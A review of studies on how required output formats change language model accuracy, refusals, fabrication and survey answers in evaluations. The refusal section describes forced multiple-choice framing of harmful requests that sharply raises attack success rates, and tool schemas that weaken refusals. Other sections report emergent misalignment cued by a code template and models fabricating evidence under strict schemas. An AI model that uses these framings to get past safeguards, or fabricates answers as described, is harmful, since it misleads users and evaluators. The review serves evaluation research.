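GPT-5.4-nano is an exception, and it shows that a model that is robust in one format may not be robust in another. It performed well with constrained decoding in JSON, but its accuracy in mathematics fell from 89% to 30% when the software enforced XML. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. The older GPT-5-nano scored 87% with the same prompt and constraint. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model for structured output mainly in JSON.

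Some scores rose under a required format, though not always because the model reasoned better. SmolLM3-3B scored below chance on GPQA in free text, and restricting its output to valid answers brought its score closer to the 25% expected from guessing. About 16% of OLMo 3.1 32B's free-text replies to the logic puzzles were guesses with no reasoning, and a required reasoning field prevented these.

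Five models also scored lower on writing quality when asked for LaTeX, by 5 to 16 points on a 100-point scale. The markup itself might have lowered the scores, so Lee and colleagues removed it and had the plain prose graded again. The scores barely changed, which suggests that the writing was worse.

### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

Lee and colleagues tested two ways of letting a model reason before its answer is formatted. In one, the model answers in free text and a second call converts the answer to the required format. Compared with answering directly in that format, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened it in two. In the other, the model reasons in a hidden scratchpad before writing the formatted reply. This improved accuracy in 43 combinations but worsened it in 11, mostly on the logic puzzles.

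The two-call method sometimes beat the free-text baseline, for example by 8 points for OLMo 3.1 32B on GPQA. If the second call only copied the answer into a new format, accuracy should have stayed the same. The second call may have corrected some mistakes or supplied answers that the extractor had missed in the free text.

These results suggest that formats do harm when they cut the reasoning short. About 71% of formatted replies were shorter than the same model's free-text reply to the same question, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Models were most likely to lose a previously correct answer on questions where the format greatly shortened or lengthened the reply. This is only a correlation, and Lee and colleagues sampled each reply once with random token choice, so some correct answers would have changed on a second run even without a format.

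### Matched prompts and three types of constraint

In experiments published in October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested their theorem that a mask cannot lower accuracy under matched conditions. Ten open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters worked on problems from GSM8K, Last Letter, a version of Last Letter with eight names, or the 2026 AIME mathematics competition. An eleventh model converted free-text answers in the two-step runs. The experiments used the same prompt with the mask on and off.

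The mask enforced only the format in some runs and added a validity constraint in others, such as requiring exactly four letters or an integer from 0 to 999. A third type, the reasoning constraint, controls how the model works through the problem, here by forcing it to begin with "Let's think step by step".

The format constraint mainly helped models that otherwise produced unreadable JSON. On Last Letter, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 23% to 87% but left Qwen3-8B's at 76%. Nguyen and colleagues count every unreadable reply as wrong, so most of the gain for such models comes from better extraction. The clearest case is Gemma 2 9B, which scored 0% on GSM8K without a mask, when only 0.2% of its replies were readable, and 87% with format and validity constraints.

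Validity constraints gave more consistent gains, up to 17.4 points for Llama 3 8B on Last Letter. In one reply, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then answered "oya". A mask requiring four letters changed the answer to "oyaa", correcting a copying mistake that followed sound reasoning. In other cases the mask only changed "28.00" to "28", which a better extraction rule could also do.

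The reasoning constraint changed GSM8K scores by between −0.3 and +2.5 points. On AIME, three models gained 1 to 2.5 points, while Qwen3.5-4B dropped from 62% to 56%. The AIME scores varied by several points between runs, so the small gains may be due to chance.

For some models, the position of the reasoning mattered much more than the mask. With format and validity constraints in place, Llama 3 8B solved 71% of the Last Letter problems when it reasoned in free text and then wrote its answer in JSON, but only 2% when it had to put the reasoning inside the JSON as well. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 93% and 89%.

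This result agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that the prompt and the layout of the reply cause most of the loss in accuracy. The mask lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points in their study but left it unchanged or raised it in the other. Different scoring rules probably explain much of this gap. Lee and colleagues gave credit for a correct answer in any form, so few correct answers were lost to formatting errors that the mask could have prevented. Their small loss doesn't contradict the theorem either, because their mask covered the reasoning as well as the answer.

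Nguyen and colleagues also ran a small test in which the constraint did not match the prompt. The prompt asked models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Bad". Accuracy was six to nine points lower than with a mask that allowed the requested labels. An evaluator could cause a similar loss by enforcing a different list of answers from the one in the prompt.

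### Very small models

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports a case in which a mask seems to greatly reduce accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into JSON objects for a calendar program. The contents were right in 91.5% of the objects when the prompt included only a request for JSON, but in 48% when the schema was enforced. All the objects were valid in both conditions, so parsing errors cannot explain the difference. In 102 of the 104 failures with the schema enforced, the only mistake was the meeting's duration, such as 180 minutes instead of 30.

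Nguyen and colleagues' theorem rules out such a loss if the prompt is the same and the schema allows every correct object the model would have written. One of these conditions may have failed, for instance if the enforced schema required a field order or spacing that the model would not have produced. The decoding software may also have contributed, since another small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, scored differently with two decoding programs. Ray does not identify the cause.

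Ray's main experiment tested three models with at most 1.7 billion parameters on five types of simple task. Accuracy was 19.7% when the prompt asked for JSON and 11.0% when a schema with only an answer field was enforced. The difference shrinks to one percentage point if correct answers in malformed JSON count as failures. Enforcement mainly changed the kind of error, raising the share of replies that were validly formatted but wrong from 49.5% to 88.9%. An evaluator who checks only whether replies parse would see an improvement. SmolLM2-1.7B did gain accuracy under the schema, because it had followed the format poorly when only prompted.

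*Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (Matveev, 2026) tests enforcement more broadly, using identical prompts, though the task was to write business records, not to reason. Enforcing JSON changed first-attempt accuracy by no more than five points for at least 15 of 21 models, but Hermes 4 405B fell from 92.5% to 35% and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 0% to 75%. The test had only four kinds of record, so a failure on one kind could move a score by 25 points. Even so, the drop for Hermes 4 405B shows that enforcement can lower accuracy in large models too.

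### Difficult tasks, long schemas and token limits

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) argues that a required format harms performance when the task already uses most of the model's capacity. Fan tested two Claude and two GPT models on several benchmarks, including 100 problems from the hardest level of a competition mathematics set. The main JSON prompt was long and asked for a restatement of the problem, known values, an approach, checked steps and an answer.

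A long prompt might itself confuse a model, so as a control Fan also used a detailed prompt that asked for the same content in ordinary prose.

| Model | Short free-text prompt | Detailed prose prompt | Detailed JSON prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The detailed instructions lowered the two weaker models' scores by eight or nine points, and the JSON format lowered them by another 19 to 28. The first and last columns also show that two models that perform equally well in free text can differ by 36 points when a format is required.

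The length limit explains most of the difference between Fan's figure for Haiku 4.5 and the finding by Lee and colleagues that the same model loses no accuracy. Fan's main runs stopped each reply after 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON replies reached that limit. When Fan raised it to 8,192 tokens, the limit that Lee and colleagues used, accuracy recovered to 84%. The schema also mattered. Haiku scored 90% with a simple schema containing one reasoning field and one answer field, as in *The Format Tax*.

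The length limit does not explain GPT-4o-mini's loss, because none of its replies reached the limit and raising it improved the score only from 34% to 36%. Fan suggests that writing valid JSON competes with reasoning for limited capacity. An analysis of 81 answers that three models got right in free text but wrong in JSON gives this some support, since the most common problem was a missing reasoning step. Letting the models reason before formatting their answers recovered about 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini.

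"Capacity" is a loose explanation, since free-text accuracy did not distinguish Haiku from Sonnet. Fan notes that Sonnet usually needed far fewer tokens to solve the same problem (a median of 94, against 665 for Haiku), which would leave more room for the format. The evidence for Sonnet's robustness is also weaker than it appears in the table. In two later reruns with the long schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, while its other scores stayed stable. Fan attributes this to a change in Anthropic's service, but nobody outside the company can check that.

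Stronger models may be affected on harder questions. Claude Opus 4.7 scored lower under JSON on both AIME problems (91.0%, down from 96.2%) and GPQA-Diamond (down 4.0 points). Neither drop is statistically significant on its own. The combined drop is significant, but Fan decided to combine them after seeing the data. The AIME gap narrowed to 2.3 points when Opus could reason in a separate phase.

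Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, are more sceptical that formats matter. They gave GPT-4o eight reasoning tasks and used causal inference to separate the instruction's influence from the output format's. Simple score comparisons showed gains, losses or no effect, depending on the task, but the causal analysis showed no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, was less sensitive to format than GPT-4o. Fan regards these results as compatible with the capacity explanation, because formats also made little difference on the easy GSM8K problems. On the hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o lost 12 points with the long JSON schema.

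The studies therefore agree more on the remedy than on the cause. Lee and colleagues, Fan and Ray all found that accuracy usually recovers when a model reasons freely and formats its answer afterwards. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the instruction, and Nguyen and colleagues support them. Fan did not test the mask, because the study did not include constrained decoding with a grammar or strict schema. The main evidence that the mask lowers accuracy is Ray's calendar experiment, which used one small model.

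### Consequences for tests of dangerous capabilities

In a test of dangerous capabilities, an output format that lowers accuracy makes a model look safer than it is, because evaluators treat a low score as evidence that the model can't help with something harmful. A malicious user would not have to use the evaluator's format and could let the model reason at length.

Formats that leave no room for reasoning are the most worrying. In Fan's experiments with hard mathematics, GPT-4o scored 56% in free text but 17% when it had to return JSON with only an answer field. Adding a reasoning field raised its score to 59%. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 60% to 10% when it had to submit its answer through a function call, an interface that passes arguments directly to a program. An evaluator who saw only the lower figures would badly underestimate both models.

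A required format probably affects questions that need only recall less. On MMLU-Pro, Fan found that requiring JSON raised Haiku's score by 15 points in law, where it led the model to evaluate each option, but lowered it by 13 points in physics, where the answer usually has to be derived. A single correction for format would therefore not work for a test that mixes factual questions with calculations.

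A required output format can also distort comparisons between models. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 were equally good at hard mathematics in free text, but the long JSON prompt would have made Haiku look much less capable. The same could happen when a developer compares a new model with its predecessor, if only one of them handles the format well.

None of these experiments used a test of dangerous capabilities, so they do not show how large the bias is on such tests. The nearest evidence comes from GPQA-Diamond, which covers graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics. In Lee and colleagues' study, five of the six open-weight models scored between 5 and 14 points lower on that test when instructed to answer in JSON. But across all formats, with and without constrained decoding, only 7 of 48 GPQA comparisons were statistically significant. The test is small, which makes losses of a few points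 hard to detect.

On questions about weapons, a strict format may also raise the score by preventing refusals. If this gain roughly offset the loss from poorer reasoning, the score would hardly change even though the format had altered many replies.

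## Experiments on refusal and honesty when the output is restricted

The best reply to a harmful request, or to a question that can't be answered from the supplied material, may be a refusal or an abstention. A restricted format may have no place for either, though it can usually fit the answer to a maths problem. Researchers have studied this by giving a model the same request twice, once letting it reply in ordinary prose and once restricting its output.

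### Required fields without a true answer

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) asked thirteen models to describe reactions they had not seen. In the main test, each model had to describe how the public had reacted to forty invented social media posts. The posts showed the number of likes and replies but not the text of any reply, so any concrete description was a fabrication.

The models answered the same question in three formats. The first was two to four sentences of prose. The second was a JSON schema in which every field accepted "insufficient_evidence" or a null value as an escape option. The third was a schema with no escape option, which required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quotation. The prompt specified the schemas but no software enforced them, so a model could still break the format.

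| Model | Fabrication in prose | Schema with escape option | Schema without escape option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open-weight models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 changed the most. It fabricated a reaction in one of 40 prose responses but in all 40 under the strict schema. There, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had not been given. It used the escape option every time it had one, so it could clearly detect that the evidence was missing.

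The 100% figure is less informative than it looks because every sentiment on the strict schema's list counts as a fabrication, so every reply that follows the schema does too. The last column therefore measures whether a model will break the format. The strict schema also changed little for most of the open-weight models, since they had already invented reactions in at least 82% of their prose replies.

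Claude Haiku 4.5 became more honest as the format became stricter. It fabricated in more than half of its prose replies, but in all 40 trials with the strict schema it refused to fill in the schema and explained in prose why it could not do so honestly. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. A program that expects JSON would record these refusals as errors.

The escape option helped only some models. GPT-5.5 and Opus nearly always used it, but eight of the nine open-weight models still fabricated at least 92% of the time. Usman then repeated the test on five open-weight models with constrained decoding, which kept the escape option available but prevented prose replies. All five fabricated in every trial. In about 200 outputs, they used the escape option 12 times for a field about the level of controversy, but never for the sentiment, the themes or the quotation.

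Usman concludes that these models do not use the option when doing so would mean not giving an answer. A possible simpler explanation is that the five models had little tendency to abstain in any format, since they had fabricated in 82% to 100% of their prose replies.

A second test used twenty customer support tickets whose phone calls nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 again fabricated in 0% of prose replies, 0% of structured replies with an escape option and 100% of structured replies without one. Most of the fabrication was in the customer sentiment field, where GPT-5.5 chose a value such as "frustrated" for all 20 tickets. It invented complaints for three tickets but never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in a text field. A metric that counts a reply as fabricated if any field is fabricated does not show this difference between fields.

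The three Claude models never fabricated on the support tickets. Under the strict schema, Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose, while Opus returned its own JSON object with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. When the ticket included a transcript, all four models filled in every field correctly, so the refusals depended on the missing evidence. Under the strict schema, Sonnet fabricated 90% of the time about a crowd but never about a customer, which shows how poorly a score transfers between topics.

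Usman also tried a system instruction that told models not to infer sentiment. It had reduced fabrication from 39% to 4% in an earlier version of the prose task. Under the strict schema, it made no difference to four of six models, including GPT-5.5. The fabrication rate of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, fell from 100% to 0% because it returned null in every field. Opus resisted fabrication with or without the instruction. These figures come from only ten trials per model.

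*PhantomFill* is the work of one independent researcher, and most of its percentages come from 20 or 40 trials. But GPT-5.5's results in prose and under the strict schema differ far too much to be due to chance, with 95% confidence intervals of 0–13% and 91–100% respectively. Grading is a bigger concern for the smaller differences, because a language model graded the prose and a fixed rule graded the JSON. The grading method cannot explain GPT-5.5's rise from 0% to 100% between the two schemas, because the same rule graded both. Usman reached the commercial models through their developers' command-line programs, which may add hidden instructions.

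### Harmful requests as forced choices

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied safety refusals in *When Choices Become Risks*. They wrote 300 harmful requests in Chinese and English and gave each to 14 models, both as an open question and as a multiple-choice question with four harmful options. On the Chinese set, the attack success rate (ASR) for GPT-4o rose from 1.0% with open questions to 31.0% with forced choices, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 0.0% to 72.3%. GPT-5's rose only from near zero to 1.7%.

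The two rates measure slightly different things. For an open question, the grader looked for harmful help. For a forced choice, it also counted a reply that selected, ranked or justified a harmful option, so the model could score as harmful by endorsing text that the evaluator had supplied. Chen and colleagues therefore added a stricter measure that counts only replies with concrete harmful content. The average across models rose on this measure too, from about 5% to more than 50% in both languages, so the looser definition does not fully explain the increase.

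These averages come from the forced-choice format that produced the highest rates of the several Chen and colleagues tried. The formats also differed in how much explanation they asked for, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not isolate one cause. For GPT-4o, the options mattered more than the explanation. Its ASR dropped from 31.0% to 8.7% without the options, but only to 30.0% when the prompt no longer asked for an explanation. The 30.0% figure is slightly puzzling because the grading rule excludes replies that are only a letter, but GPT-4o presumably repeated the text of the option it chose.

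Chen and colleagues then added a fifth option that allowed the model to refuse. The table gives the results on the English set.

| Model | ASR with four harmful options | ASR with a refusal option added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |

For five of the six models, most of the measured harm disappeared once the format included a way to refuse. The exception, Llama-3.1-8B, chose the refusal option in only 2.0% of its replies, refused in its own words in 33.3% and gave an unsafe reply in the rest. An extractor that accepted only option letters would have missed nearly all of its refusals.

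Another control kept the harmful question and the format but replaced the harmful options with benign ones. Across the four models tested, the share of replies with concrete harmful content fell from 27–71% to at most 2%, so the grader was not labelling every multiple-choice answer as harmful. The models still usually chose an option, which suggests that the format kept them answering and the options determined how harmful the answer was.

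Models can still refuse when restricted to multiple-choice answers. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, gave models questions with two wrong options and told them to reply only with A or B. On 50 questions where the options were unsafe or plainly wrong, such as two dangerous ways to use household bleach, GPT-4o refused to choose 88% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 96% of the time. When the prompt required one of the two options, the rates fell to 68% and 82%.

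The same models were much less reliable on harmless questions. When asked simple addition questions with two wrong options, GPT-4o never objected under the standard prompt, and Llama 3.1 405B objected 42.5% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet objected 99% of the time if the prompt warned that the right answer might be missing, but almost never without the warning. These models all scored at least 94% when one option was correct, so they were able to do the arithmetic. The instruction to reply with a letter was part of the cause, because the four models that Góral and colleagues tested without it objected more often.

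Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies to the kind of options offered. In the bleach question, neither option is a good answer, so a model that is just trying to answer correctly has a reason to reject both. In their own questions, the options are plausible answers to a harmful request, so only a concern for safety would stop the model from choosing one. This explanation is reasonable but untested, since the studies also used different models, prompts and graders.

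### Tool schemas in the input

A schema can also affect refusals without limiting the reply. An agent is a language model that can call external tools, for example to send an email or query a database. Its prompt usually contains a schema for each tool that gives the tool's name, purpose and arguments. These schemas don't constrain the output, because the model can ignore the tools and write a refusal in prose.

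In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot but 3% as an agent. The agent's input contained the same requests plus a description of its role, instructions for using tools and the tool schemas. To find out which of these additions mattered, they measured the "refusal direction" in three open-weight models. Earlier research had identified this direction as a pattern in a model's internal activations that is stronger for harmful requests than for benign ones. Pan and colleagues scored each request by the strength of the pattern and calculated how often a harmful request scored higher than a benign one. A value of 1 means the pattern separates the two perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

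| Input | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Chat, lengthened to match the agent input | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Agent role and instructions, no tool schemas | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Agent with tool schemas | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| The same schemas with nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |
| The same tools described in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |

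The tool schemas caused the largest drop in all three models, and the length of the input explained little of it. The last two rows distinguish the effect of the schemas' form from that of their content. Replacing the meaningful words with nonsense, while keeping the schemas' structure, left the separation low. Describing the same tools in plain text, without JSON syntax, nesting or type declarations, restored most or all of the lost separation. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use teaches models to associate schemas with taking action.

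For harmful requests, switching from plain text to a schema moved Llama-3.1-8B's activations away from the refusal direction at every layer. Subtracting this shift during generation, to test whether it affects behaviour, raised refusals from 5% to 47.5% and cut harmful tool calls from 95% to 45%. Doubling the strength of the intervention made 77.5% of the outputs unusable. This is good evidence that the shift contributes to unsafe behaviour in one small model, but the intervention is too crude to estimate precisely how much.

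Evidence from larger models is mixed. Pan and colleagues asked four models to judge the safety of each request before acting on it, with the tools described either as schemas or in plain text. The average refusal rate was 45.0% with schemas and 70.6% with plain text, but GPT-5.4-mini refused more often with schemas (66.4%) than with plain text (57.4%).

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) turned a chat prompt into an agent prompt step by step and measured refusals at each stage. Their eight open-weight models refused an average of 92% of harmful requests in chat and 94% with an added system prompt written for agents. The average fell to 77% when the models could also see tools but were told to reply in conversation, and to 53% when they were told to call a tool. Visible tools thus lowered refusals even when the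 requested output was still ordinary text. The total drop ranged from 16 points for Gemma 4 12B to 84 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

The grading method changed at the same step where the refusal rate dropped. Rodríguez and colleagues used a grader model for the two conditions without tools, but checked for calls to the relevant tools when tools were available. The second method could count a model as refusing when it gives harmful advice in prose without calling a tool. If that happened, the real drop in refusals is larger than the measured one.

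Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found this kind of hidden harm in *Before Retrieval Begins*. They gave seven open-weight models a tool for reading web pages and graded every reply, whether or not it included a tool call. Mistral-7B used the tool for only 7.8% of harmful requests, and an evaluator who counted harm only after a tool call would have reported that figure as the harm rate. The model also answered many requests from memory, which brought the true total to 67.2%. An evaluator who read only the text would have missed some tool calls, because in 33.6% of the cases where a model called the tool for a harmful request, it also wrote a refusal.

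Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, followed individual requests from chat to a setting where models could use tools. Of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. The figure for Command R 7B is low partly because it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, though every one of those calls was unsafe. The agent prompts also named specific tools, while the chat prompts did not, so the difference between the settings combines the effect of the tools with that of a more direct instruction to use them.

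### Answer templates and emergent misalignment

A required format can also cue behavior that a model learned in training. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, may give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment and found it more often when the questions resembled coding tasks.

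Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, measured the effect of answer format. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the models eight questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly. In half the runs, a system prompt told the model to write its answer as a Python string inside a short code template.

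| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, no template | GPT-4o, template | GPT-4.1, no template | GPT-4.1, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The percentages are the shares of misaligned answers. A safety test in plain prose would have found almost nothing wrong with these models. Before this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the template, so the template alone does not make answers look misaligned to the grader. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model. They greatly reduced the effect in GPT-4o by training it on 10,000 ordinary conversations after the insecure code. It then gave misaligned answers in 0.41% of cases with the template, about ten times as often as without it.

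The template probably works as a cue rather than a restriction, since the model can still write anything inside the string, including a refusal. Dubiński and colleagues also produced the effect without requiring any format. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. Afterwards, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. The code template also contains the words "COMPLETE CODE HERE", so the experiment does not show whether the string format or the mention of code triggers the behaviour.

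Changing the output format can therefore reveal a real property of the model that the standard format hides. Here the prose test gave the wrong result, although concerns about output constraints are usually about the restricted test.

### Schemas that made little difference or helped

Li (2026) found in *When JSON Is Not Enough* that enforcing a schema made some models slightly safer. Four open-weight models converted 300 restaurant orders to JSON, including some orders the restaurant should not have accepted, such as satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy. Every prompt asked for JSON and included the schema. In half of the runs, the provider's software also enforced the schema, so the comparison separates the effect of enforcement from that of the format instruction.

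| Model | Unsafe orders accepted, schema in prompt only | Unsafe orders accepted, schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.0% | 41.7% |

The percentages use all 300 orders as the denominator. Only the improvements for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B are statistically significant. "Unsafe" here includes accepting dishes or extras that are not on the menu. Enforcement reduced acceptance of unavailable dishes from 58.3% to 51.7% on average, but acceptance of orders that conflicted with an allergy hardly changed (36.7% to 35.8%). The study is therefore weak evidence that enforcement improves safety judgements, though it shows that enforcement need not make them worse.

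Li's schema let the models reject an order for safety or ask for clarification instead of accepting it. They could therefore give the right answer without breaking the format, unlike models given the strict schema in *PhantomFill*.

*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports another case in which the format hardly mattered. Eight models had to approve or deny requests according to fixed rules, and some requests included an emotional story that should not have affected the decision. The story changed the approval rate by less than one percentage point, whether the model answered in free text or in JSON. Here too, the schema allowed the model to either approve or deny.

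These results suggest that a restriction does the most damage when it excludes the right answer.

### Which changes would also occur in deployment

Whether a change in behaviour is an artefact depends on what the evaluator wants to predict. If a test only lets the model answer with a letter but users will talk to it in prose, the test's refusal rate is an artefact. But if a company's software requires the same restricted format, the restricted test is more realistic, and a high refusal rate in prose is falsely reassuring.

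GPT-5.5 is likely to invent sentiments outside the test too, because companies use language models to fill in forms, and a required sentiment field is ordinary in such forms. The test still exaggerates how often this happens, because every input in its main condition lacked the necessary evidence. In real support tickets, the number of invented sentiments would depend on how many calls lacked a transcript, which *PhantomFill* does not estimate.

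The loss of refusals in agents also matters outside the tests, because deployed agents need descriptions of their tools. An evaluator who used Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate of 58% in chat to predict its behaviour as an agent would be badly wrong. But the agent tests still simplify deployment. Gupta and colleagues gave their models tools but no memory or planning software, and a real system may have a separate filter that blocks dangerous calls.

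Chen and colleagues' forced choices are harder to classify. A user could type these questions, so a model that replies with harmful detail has really provided it. But the resulting ASR does not estimate how often the model would help with a plain request, and ordinary forms seldom offer only harmful options. An evaluator should report this ASR separately, not as a correction to the open-question rate.

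Emergent misalignment under the code template would carry over to deployment only if the model's training included similar harmful examples. The code formatting that triggers it would then be present all the time in a coding assistant but might almost never appear in a general chatbot.

Commercial interfaces can let a model refuse even when its output is constrained. OpenAI's interface returns the refusal in a separate value. Anthropic's returns a successful response with its own stop reason and the category of policy involved, and the company warns developers that monitoring only error rates will miss these refusals. When an evaluator restricts an open-weight model to a list of letters, the model has no separate way to refuse, so the test may remove refusals that the commercial product would keep. Both companies describe refusals on safety or policy grounds, so the schema would probably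 still need a value for cases where the model merely lacks evidence.

The way an evaluator handles invalid output can distort results even when the test and the product use the same schema. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), a language model had to label 200 prompts in a structured format, and eight of its responses (4%) were invalid. All eight were refusals or messages that encouraged the user to seek help, and all came from the 22 prompts marked as harmful and related to self-harm. An evaluator who excluded invalid responses would lose 36% of that group and nothing from the other prompts. In a deployed product, the software would still receive those eight replies and might show them to the user, try again or discard them.

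## Surveys that force models to choose between fixed answers

Researchers use questionnaires to measure a language model's values, political leaning or preferences. They do this partly because a model with a political lean could influence millions of users, and partly because a model may have to weigh one value against another, for instance when it can only protect somebody's privacy by lying. Many of the questions come from surveys designed for people, such as the World Values Survey. The questions have no correct answers, so evaluators cannot use an answer key to detect distortion caused by the format.

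### Why evaluators exclude neutral answers

Most questionnaires present a statement and a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The evaluator scores each answer and adds up the scores. Other questionnaires ask the model to choose between two values or two actions, and the evaluator ranks the values by how often the model chooses each one. A neutral answer adds nothing to a total and leaves a gap or a tie in a ranking. Many evaluators therefore omit the neutral option and tell the model it must choose, or they discard neutral answers and refusals afterwards.

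Fixed options also make large studies feasible. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends them by arguing that its experiments needed millions of responses and that collecting these as open text would have taken too much computing power. It also cites earlier evidence that models lean in the same direction on different questionnaires.

Some surveys keep the neutral answers. In *Think Again!*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) offered ten models a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint and a separate "Refused" option. They measured how strongly each model took sides, from 0 (always neutral or refusing) to 1 (always at an extreme). Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.79 and Qwen 2.5 72B scored 0.36, so some models take strong positions even when they can stay neutral or refuse.

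### Forced and open answers to the Political Compass

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) started the debate about forced answers. It examines the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The test offers four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral one. Röttger and colleagues found 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models, 10 of which used prompts meant to force a choice. Some of the 10 described forcing a choice as a way to bring out a model's true biases.

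Röttger and colleagues first gave ten models the propositions and the four options without telling them to pick one. Four, including three of the four GPT versions, never chose an option. The most compliant model, Mistral 7B v0.1, chose one 76% of the time. In a sample of 100 replies that did not choose, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, 63 argued both sides and 22 argued one side. Only 6 were refusals. Most of the replies that forced-choice prompts are meant to prevent therefore had some content.

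The researchers then added four increasingly forceful instructions, ending with the claim that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The two GPT-4 versions still almost never chose an answer. The GPT-3.5 versions complied at least 81% of the time, and the Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but stopped choosing when the prompt mentioned dire consequences. A forced-choice study can therefore score only the models that comply with its particular instruction.

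Röttger and colleagues compared multiple-choice answers with open answers from GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B v0.1. The open prompts asked for a text such as a blog post or an opinion piece, and GPT-4 labelled whether each text agreed with the proposition. These labels matched human ones in at least 99% of a sample of 200. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in open text. Mistral did the same for 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition.

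Most of these switches moved the models towards the economic right and towards libertarian positions on the test's own scales. But every switch was from agreement to disagreement, so the cause may not be political. A tendency to accept statements in multiple choice, or to argue against them in essays, would produce the same pattern. The open prompts also told the models to take a clear stance, so this experiment compares two kinds of forced answer. It doesn't show what the models would have written if they were free to stay neutral.

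### Letting models stay neutral

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) tested how letting models decline to choose affects the agreement between their stated preferences (which of two values a model says matters more) and their revealed preferences (which action it picks in a dilemma where values conflict). In the study, 24 models compared 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then responded to 3,000 dilemmas. A model had to pick one side in the forced version, but could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" in the expanded version.

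When neutral answers were allowed, the models gave them in 48.2% to 100% of the stated comparisons. Mahajan and colleagues dropped these answers, ranked the values by the remaining choices, and calculated the rank correlation between the stated and revealed rankings. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Agreement between the rankings |
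|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Generally much higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

An evaluator could therefore report that Llama 3.1 405B mostly acts on its stated values or that it hardly does, depending on whether the first questionnaire had a neutral option. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, more capable models showed better agreement under the second protocol (a correlation of 0.58), but the relationship was not significant under the other two.

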